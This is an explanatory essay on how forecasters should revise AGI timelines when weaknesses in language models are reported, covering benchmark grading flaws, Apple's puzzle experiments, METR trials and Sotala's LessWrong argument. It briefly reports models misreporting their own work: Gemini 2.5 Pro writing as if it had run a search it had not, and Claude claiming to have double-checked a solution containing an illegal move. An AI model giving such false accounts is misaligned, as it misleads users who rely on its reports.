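# How to revise AGI timelines when a weakness is found in large language models

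## AGI timelines and why a weakness in language models bears on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work that human experts can. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. Most timelines today are based on the progress of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, so news about what these models can and cannot do affects these forecasts.

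News of a weakness in language models is often confusing because the models' abilities are uneven. A model that solves problems most specialists can't will fail at something a careful office worker gets right, and researchers keep finding new cases. Anyone with an AGI timeline then has to decide whether to move the expected date, and by how much. Sometimes it should hardly move, and sometimes a delay of years is reasonable, depending on what caused the failure, how often comparable failures have gone away, and what the forecaster means by AGI.

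As of December 2026, language models' abilities are extremely uneven. Models have proved famous theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities verified that proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

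The remaining failures can be hard even to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, had Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and its readings of the poems took no account of what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and the model then fixed it in minutes.

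### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a program whose weights, an enormous set of numbers, determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, names three areas of work behind the model: pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the fragment that actually came next a little more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

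Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on existing text. The model tries the task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. This suits work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction.

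Developers use the same technique to train models to reason before answering. The model writes out its reasoning at length, trying one approach, dropping it and trying another before it gives an answer. Reasoning this way uses more computation on the problem but does not change the model's weights.

Additional software, called a scaffold, lets the model use tools and returns the results to it as text. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software. In everyday use, "the model" usually means this whole system, and a failure can come from any part of it.

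A language model's weights are fixed at release. If a user corrects the model, the correction helps only while the conversation, or a note saved from it, is in the text the model receives. The weights don't improve until the developer's next round of training, so the model lacks continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after release. An AGI timeline therefore depends less on whether today's model has a weakness than on whether its successors will.

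### What a timeline states

Strictly speaking, an AGI timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 36%, leaving 64% for later years and for never. The forecaster can move that 36% by a point or two in response to modest evidence, which is awkward to do with a single date. A single date also hides how widely the probability is spread. Two forecasters may both name 2033 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not, while one puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 10% and the other at 40%. Someone who has to prepare for an early arrival needs to know which of those estimates to believe.

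The best-known recent forecast shows how a single year misleads. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI passes human experts during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians, the dates with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because such distributions have a long tail. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could take decades. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled a median of around 2031 at the time of publication in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

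*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A newly found weakness is evidence about the technical side of such a forecast, but it has little bearing on whether governments or companies will choose to slow down.

### Which milestone, and which weaknesses count

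*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions of AGI, from doing most economically valuable work to transforming the economy. The choice of definition can affect a timeline more than any other factor. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is justified, because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as developers to build them, but part comes from the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it affects society. A weakness in a model bears most directly on when the capability first exists.

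Even when milestones are defined by capability, a weakness can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, gives dates for two such milestones in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI help with coding. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to AGI in the sense used here.

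Mollick noticed that language models give thin readings of poetry. No AI company would keep its engineers because of this weakness, so it shouldn't change the forecast date of the Automated Coder. It may change the date for TED-AI, because the experts TED-AI has to match include the best literary critics.

A weakness at tracing a fault through a large, unfamiliar program counts against both milestones, and it may count twice against the later one. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explained that the group forecasts the automation of coding first, then of AI research as a whole, then AGI. The group thinks the later steps could follow quickly because automated research would speed up AI progress. A delay in coding would then push back everything after it. The same reasoning makes the poetry problem look less serious, because it may not last long if AI is doing most AI research by the time it is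 the main problem left.

### Time horizon as a measure of progress

Many forecasters have used the time horizon to estimate how far away coding milestones are. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

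The figure is an average, so a model can have a respectable horizon and still never succeed on a whole group of tasks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It likens its human completion times to those of a new hire rather than someone who knows the project.

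The measurements are also noisy. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might cut the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update has longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

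Turning horizons into a date also requires guessing how the horizon will grow and what length it must reach for coding to be fully automated. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. Lifland nevertheless expects growth to outpace an exponential eventually, because an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the curve has to steepen at some point. That seems right, but it leaves the timing unknown. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that people "disagree wildly" about the horizon needed for full automation.

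### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Whatever the measure, someone who learns of a weakness needs a rule for how much to revise their timeline. Probability theory provides one, which a household example can illustrate.

Suppose a lamp goes dark because either its bulb has burnt out or a fuse has blown. The last ten times this happened in the house, the cause was the bulb nine times and a fuse once. That record is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a stated class of comparable past cases. It gives odds of 1 to 9 that the cause is a fuse.

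Then somebody notices that the radio on the same circuit is silent. A blown fuse would certainly silence it. If the bulb is to blame, the radio would be silent only by coincidence, say 5% of the time. The silence is therefore 20 times as probable with a blown fuse as with a burnt-out bulb, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule in its odds form combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

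Here that is 1/9 × 20 = 20/9, or odds of 20 to 9 for the fuse. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 20/29, or about 69%. The radio was a strong clue, but fuses seldom blow in this house, so there is still a fair chance that the bulb is at fault. The base rate is only as reliable as the cases it comes from, so ten cases from a house with newer wiring would be a poor guide.

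The dark lamp itself does nothing to decide between bulb and fuse. Either fault would produce it, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

### Two readings of a weakness

A language model's failure often has two quite different possible explanations. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

One possible explanation is a training gap, a weakness that more or better training of the present kind would remove. No automatic checker can tell whether an evaluation is useful, so reinforcement learning has had little feedback to train on. If developers had a good way of scoring evaluation designs, or enough examples scored by experts, later models should improve as they did at coding. On this explanation, there is little reason to change a timeline, which presumably already allowed for further training.

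The other is a missing ability, a weakness that present methods cannot remove in general. For example, knowing what is worth measuring may take a kind of judgement that models won't gain from any amount of training to predict text or earn rewards on checkable tasks. Training on evaluation design might then improve that skill but leave the same lack of judgement in the next unfamiliar job. In that case, AGI would require a new way of building or training models, as big a change as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or training for reasoning. Finding it could take a long time, or somebody could publish it as soon as next spring.

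A training gap and a missing ability would both produce the failure, so a forecaster needs other evidence to tell which one caused it. Before looking for that evidence, the forecaster checks that the failure is real and does not come from the test or the scaffold. The next step is to find out how often developers overcame past weaknesses, how long it took them, and how often new methods arrived when the field needed one. The forecaster uses all of this to calculate a new distribution for a stated milestone, then repeats the process when the next generation of models comes out, usually within months.

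## Checking that the failure is real

Many reported failures of language models turn out to be faults in the test, so forecasters who hear of a new weakness should check the finding before changing their timeline. The checks cover the task and how it was graded, what tools the model had and how much room it had to answer, which model was tested and how many times it was run, and how well people do under the same conditions. A paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025 is a good practice case because it failed some of these checks and passed others.

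### Apple's puzzle experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

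The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each paired with a version that answers without long reasoning. Both could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but on the hardest, accuracy fell to about zero for both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks and almost never with 8. It also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made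 hardly any difference.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Such barriers would mean that the models lack an ability, which would be a reason to expect AGI later. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the result made it seem very unlikely that models like Claude or o3 would ever reach AGI.

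### Solvable tasks and correct grading

The first version of the Apple paper included river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, and counted the models as failing them. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles, and replied that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

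False alarms of this sort often give every model, however strong, a score of exactly zero. Such a score is a reason to check whether anyone has produced a correct answer and whether the grader would accept it.

Faulty grading can also make progress seem to stall. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, each with automated tests that decide whether a fix is correct. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if it used another name.

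That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the apparent plateau was close to the highest score the sound problems allowed. Some of the successes were also suspect, because OpenAI found that the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions.

Physics benchmarks had worse problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks, most of them in answers by GPT-5.6-Sol. The question or the reference answer was flawed in 194 cases, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95. Only 19 were real model errors. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

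GPT-5.6-Sol's published score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, was 32.3%, but it rose to 87.5% after physicists corrected the benchmark. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only the 54 of 70 problems that the physicists could check and keep. But before they reworded any problems, the model had already scored 82.6% on the 56 they checked, so most of the difference came from the grading.

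Even experts' own answers can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the researchers at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model had been right in every such case.

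These problems matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions are faulty and no answer to them can pass. If a weak model also gets 50 of the sound questions wrong, faulty questions account for 10 of its 60 failures. For a strong model that gets only 2 sound questions wrong, they account for 10 of 12. A surprising failure by one of the best models therefore deserves more suspicion than the same failure by a weak one.

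The failures that remain after the corrections are more informative than the original scores. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics problem that asks for the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol did the physics correctly and got 48, 16 and 128, but then lost track of the question and added up their reciprocals.

### Room to answer and the usual tools

A model that can solve a problem can still fail it by running out of space for the answer. The signs are an answer that is empty, breaks off, or ends with a remark that the rest follows the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no valid answer to one of the physics problems that Chandra and colleagues set, because it kept hitting its output limit. It solved the same problem in a separate run without web search.

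Lawsen argued that the limit on output tokens explained much of the Tower of Hanoi result. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. With a limit of 64,000, no model could have written out a full solution for 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12.

But the collapse came at around 8 disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus made this objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and I think it rules out output limits as the main explanation.

 

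An earlier version of Lawsen's paper put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, exactly where the collapse began, by wrongly assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. The corrected version gives a higher limit.

Lawsen's remaining argument was that models sometimes cut a long answer short even when they have room to finish it. One wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This explains unfinished answers but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move in the 8-disk puzzle typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves required.

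A constant error rate doesn't explain the collapse either. A model that made an error on 2% of moves, whatever the size of the puzzle, would complete the 31 moves of the 5-disk version correctly only about 53% of the time (0.98³¹). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so almost every time, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

Tools made a much bigger difference. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely.

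Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a tool would hide a lack of it. They compared the puzzles to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand even though software could do it. Marcus used the same comparison, and added that success with code supports his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbols and rules, such as program code, alongside neural networks.

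For a timeline, the performance of the system with its usual tools matters more, because it will have those tools when it does the work. An Automated Coder will have a computer, so an inability to list a thousand moves by hand would not cause any delay unless the same fault appeared in work that no program can do for it. Marcus fairly points out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web, and that fetching one is little help with a new problem. A better test would use an unfamiliar puzzle and let the model write its own program.

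### The model, the prompt and the number of runs

A reported failure may be a false alarm. The models tested in a paper are often no longer the best available by the time it comes out, and a newer model may not have the same problem. The failure may also disappear when somebody rewords the request or tries again.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of Apple's puzzles a month later with Gemini 2.5 Pro, testing each version ten times. They used only solvable river crossings. The model had little trouble with boats for two, although the models in Apple's study had failed to get three pairs across in one. It also got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but the larger boat makes the puzzle easy. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

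The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. The researchers asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle. Gemini still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They had trouble from 4 disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

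Repeated runs matter because a model's output is partly random. A model that fails 40% of the time will fail five independent runs in a row only about 1% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used 25 attempts, which was enough to rule out bad luck. They also tried DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 disks instead of 9.

Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition, and warn that this makes the scores uncertain. A single run can be misleading. GLM 5.3, for example, solved fewer physics problems with web search (21) than without it (26), because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and the error spread through the rest of the set.

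### People under the same conditions

AGI, as defined here, has to match human experts, so a failure that experts share is no obstacle to it. Comparing a model with a perfect solver instead of a person leads to a false alarm. Marcus concedes that many people get the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi wrong, but he thinks AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should not lose its place. That is reasonable to want, but it is a stricter milestone than matching experts, and a forecaster should not switch to it halfway through an argument.

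The comparison also has to be fair to people. Someone with real disks can see the current position at every step without having to remember it. With the algorithm on a sheet of paper, a patient adult could probably finish all 255 moves. The models also had the algorithm and room to write down each position, but they still failed. This makes the experiment with the supplied algorithm more troubling than the collapse itself. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, also stressed this experiment in a message to Marcus.

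Part of Apple's finding therefore still holds. In mid-2025, leading reasoning models could not reliably carry out a long, well-known procedure by hand. This is a much narrower claim than saying that they face a fundamental barrier to reasoning, and it leaves open whether better training would fix the problem.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's rebuttal because it contained mathematical errors and Lawsen had meant it as a joke. Both are good reasons to check its arguments one by one. But the unsolvable river crossings in Apple's paper were a real mistake, and the researchers changed the paper.

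### METR's trials of AI coding tools

A sound finding can still mislead if it is old. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

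The trial does well on the checks above. The tasks were real, the developers had the usual tools, and people working without AI provided the comparison. It is weaker evidence about other developers and about tools released after early 2025. METR (2025) thought the more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true.

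METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, which are speedups of about 1.2 times (1/0.82) and 1.04 times (1/0.96). Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR believes these estimates are too low, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

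For example, suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9 times. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no speedup.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of 20% using assumptions chosen to favour high values. In May, METR (2026) turned to a survey, but warned that people struggle to answer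 complex quantitative questions accurately.

The scores on the unsolvable river crossings were wrong when Apple's researchers measured them and were never evidence about the models, so a forecaster should delete them. The 19% slowdown was probably true of those developers in early 2025 and is probably out of date now. A forecaster should stop counting it as a current weakness but keep it in the record of past ones, because a base rate needs cases of weaknesses that went away as well as those that lasted.

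### A checklist, and what a failed check changes

Before revising a timeline, a forecaster can ask:

- Has anyone produced a correct answer, and would the grader accept it in a different form?
- Did the answer fit within the output limit, and did the model have its usual tools?
- Do today's best models still fail, with a sensible prompt and several runs?
- How do experts do with the same information, time and tools?

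If the test was at fault, it would have produced the same low score whether or not the models lacked the ability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the timeline should stay where it was. If only part of the finding holds up, as with Apple's puzzles, only that part should affect the timeline.

Often it is unclear whether the failure is real, and then the revision should shrink in proportion to the doubt. Suppose a forecaster would lower the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 by four percentage points if the weakness were certainly real. If there is a 50% chance that the test was faulty, and a faulty test would be no reason to change the forecast, the forecaster should lower it by two points.

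A correction can also make the expected date of AGI earlier. Someone who took the 32.3% on CritPt at face value, and added years to their forecast for models to learn physics, should remove some of those years.

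## Telling a gap in training from a missing ability

Once a forecaster is satisfied that a failure is real, the next step is to find out whether it comes from a gap in training or a missing ability. Kaj Sotala's April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong is a good case to study. Sotala used a varied set of failures to argue for a missing ability, and gave up part of the argument in the discussion that followed.

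### Sotala's failures

Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, gave five models a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares. Each move slides one piece one square up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the task was to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. An online solver found a 15-move solution. No shorter one is possible, because three of the pieces start two squares from their targets and the other three start three squares away (3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15).

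Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it had double-checked its solution to a sliding puzzle several times, but at move 7 it slid a piece called Snake into an occupied square. Snake then disappeared from the diagram, and when it reappeared, a piece called Star was missing. When Sotala asked what had happened at move 7, Claude's correction repeated the illegal move in different words. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each made an illegal diagonal move. GPT-4.5 also gave 30 moves as the minimum, and its only justification was that it had been careful.

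A small change in the request fixed this. Sotala first asked in general terms how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When Sotala gave it the same puzzle in the next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves.

The other failures had little to do with puzzles. Sotala told models acting as a coach to ask exactly one question at a time, but Claude and every GPT model up to GPT-4o kept asking several. Another user, whom Sotala quotes, repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe in a single conversation by using the same fork, a move that creates two threats at once. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning.

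Claude also made odd mistakes in fiction. It gave a child of two or three the inner life of a much older one. It had federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, although their own authority would have let them in. A character left an object in a jacket, hung the jacket in a closet, and later in the scene touched the object in her pocket.

### The template argument

A little training on any of these tasks would fix the failure, which is why Sotala said that later success on these particular tasks would be no evidence about AGI. The models had already seen vast numbers of games, instructions and stories, yet they failed at these tasks, many of which a schoolchild could do. Sotala argued that if all that training does not carry over to tasks this easy, it probably won't carry over to the new problems that an AGI would have to handle.

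To explain the failures, Sotala draws on Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong contributor. Ruthenis thinks that a model retrieves the closest match from a huge store of template problems, fills in some details, and solves that. People may start from a template too, but they can rework it until it fits the problem. Ruthenis compares this to filling in an irregular outline. People colour it in with a pencil, while models cover it with ready-made paper shapes. With enough shapes, the match can be as close as anyone likes, but a complicated outline needs an enormous number of them.

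The account fits the errors in fiction well, since investigators in stories often go undercover and most characters think like adults or older children. It fits the vanishing puzzle pieces less well, and Sotala lists spatial reasoning as a separate possible cause.

A single failure favours neither explanation, but Sotala's collection of failures on easy tasks in unrelated areas somewhat favours a missing ability. One missing ability would account for all of them, while the alternative requires a separate training gap for each. But people write posts about surprising failures and not about the thousands of easy tasks that models get right, so a collection like this would probably turn up in either case. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a missing ability seems generous enough.

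Sotala expected models to keep improving at mathematics and programming without producing much that was new, and Ruthenis suggested that the template method might level off at around GPT-4's abilities. Models have since proved famous theorems, and these proofs count against both predictions. But the joyless literature course and METR's useless evaluation designs support the doubts about work that no program can check.

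### Replies from eggsyntax and Seth Herd

A researcher who posts as eggsyntax replied that it is very hard to tell a model that can't generalise from one that generalises unreliably but is improving. Both fail today. For example, a model that gets each move of the sliding puzzle right 90% of the time will complete 15 moves only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). At 99% per move, it will complete them 86% of the time. Someone who tested only the first model might well conclude that it couldn't keep track of a board at all, though the second has the same ability and is just more reliable. Keeping track of a board is one of the problems on which eggsyntax had seen successive models improve.

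In the same reply, eggsyntax warned that people had often named a decisive failure that new models then overcame within months. Sotala answered that the record can also be read the other way, since with each new model somebody says it has finally got beyond templates, and then users find failures of the same kind.

Seth Herd, who has written about adding memory and other systems to language models, agreed that a bare transformer probably won't reach AGI, but expected agents built on transformers to get there without a breakthrough. Herd argued that people generalise poorly too. When psychologists teach someone a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the person often doesn't apply what they learned. People get round this by thinking carefully and remembering their conclusions. Developers were already training models to reason carefully, and they could add memory with existing techniques.

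The comparison with people is somewhat persuasive. One commenter tried to solve the sliding puzzle as a model would, by writing text without drawing or copying anything, and repeatedly had to note mistakes, including pieces in the wrong place. The commenter reached the correct 15 moves but was only 80% sure of them. Still, the commenter noticed the errors along the way, while Claude missed its own despite claiming to have checked.

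Sotala replied to Herd that transformers might well reach AGI, but would probably need at least a few more breakthroughs first. They disagree partly about what to call a breakthrough. Sotala might count better memory as one, while Herd might consider it ordinary engineering. A timeline depends more on how long the work will take than on what it is called.

### Why Sotala's 70% fell to 30%

In the original post, Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. A longer chain of reasoning doesn't help if it starts in the wrong direction or includes illegal moves.

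One commenter compared the failures to optical illusions. A lifetime of feedback helps people cope with illusions, and a model might need similar feedback during training. Long training for reasoning seemed the only stage likely to provide it. Sotala objected at first that reasoning had improved mathematics and code but had made no clear difference to Claude's fiction.

Sotala then assumed the opposite, that reasoning models would get better at these tasks, and asked how they would do it. A coaching model could go through its instructions one at a time and check that it was following each. A model writing a story could keep checking whether anything in it was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier passage. Claude could often correct such errors once somebody pointed them out, so it lacked the habit of looking for them. Developers could teach that habit, then train the model on the corrected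 results so that it would get things right the first time. Sotala cut the 70% to "something like 30% at most".

That drop from 70% to 30% changes the odds from 7:3 to 3:7, which would take a likelihood ratio of about 5 (49/9). This is a large change to make because of an argument alone, with no new experiment, but it is reasonable because the 70% had rested partly on not seeing how longer reasoning could help.

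Later comments on the post support this for some of the tasks. Users reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini-high solved the sliding puzzle, o1 and o3 by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. It described the right search, wrote as if it had run it, and answered 23. GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, but its reasoning version blocked the fork and won.

### The survey's three kinds of failure

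*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from the architecture and affect many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations affect a particular area, such as reasoning about what other people believe. Robustness failures occur when a model seems competent until someone slightly changes the question.

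A failure that the survey calls "fundamental" may still be a gap in training rather than a missing ability. One such failure is weak inhibitory control, which means that models stick to a learned pattern after the situation has changed. This is very close to Sotala's diagnosis. Researchers attribute it both to the way attention spreads out over complex input and to the training objective of predicting the next word. Yet the remedies that Song and colleagues list include further training on examples with deliberate interference, as well as changes to the architecture.

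Models' biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, also have mixed causes. Some come from human writing, some from the preferences of the people who rate answers, and some from the transformer's design, in which each word fragment can draw only on earlier ones. Better data might fix the first two kinds. But the survey also notes that biases developers have reduced in one context often return in another, as they would if an ability were missing.

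The type of failure therefore doesn't settle its cause. Five tests can help, and some are much more informative than others.

### Fresh variants

A model can do well on a published test because it has the ability or because its training data included the questions. To find out which, researchers write a program that produces new versions of each question. Eggsyntax thinks such tests are essential because so many test questions have already leaked into training data.

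The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from Apple. The researchers turned 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions. In a final set, they added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

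In one of those problems, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
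|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data. The drop in scores when names and numbers were changed is weak evidence for that. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points (√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100)), so Phi-3-mini's fall of 4.3 points could easily be chance. The researchers concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

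Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

The remaining drops had different causes. When Phi-2 could write a program to do the arithmetic, it did as well on the new versions as on the old, so its problem was probably calculation. Gemma 2B recovered when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities and the goal separately, which suggests it had been mixing up what the numbers referred to. Only two models left Długosz and colleagues with no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. All the models they tested were small and are now old.

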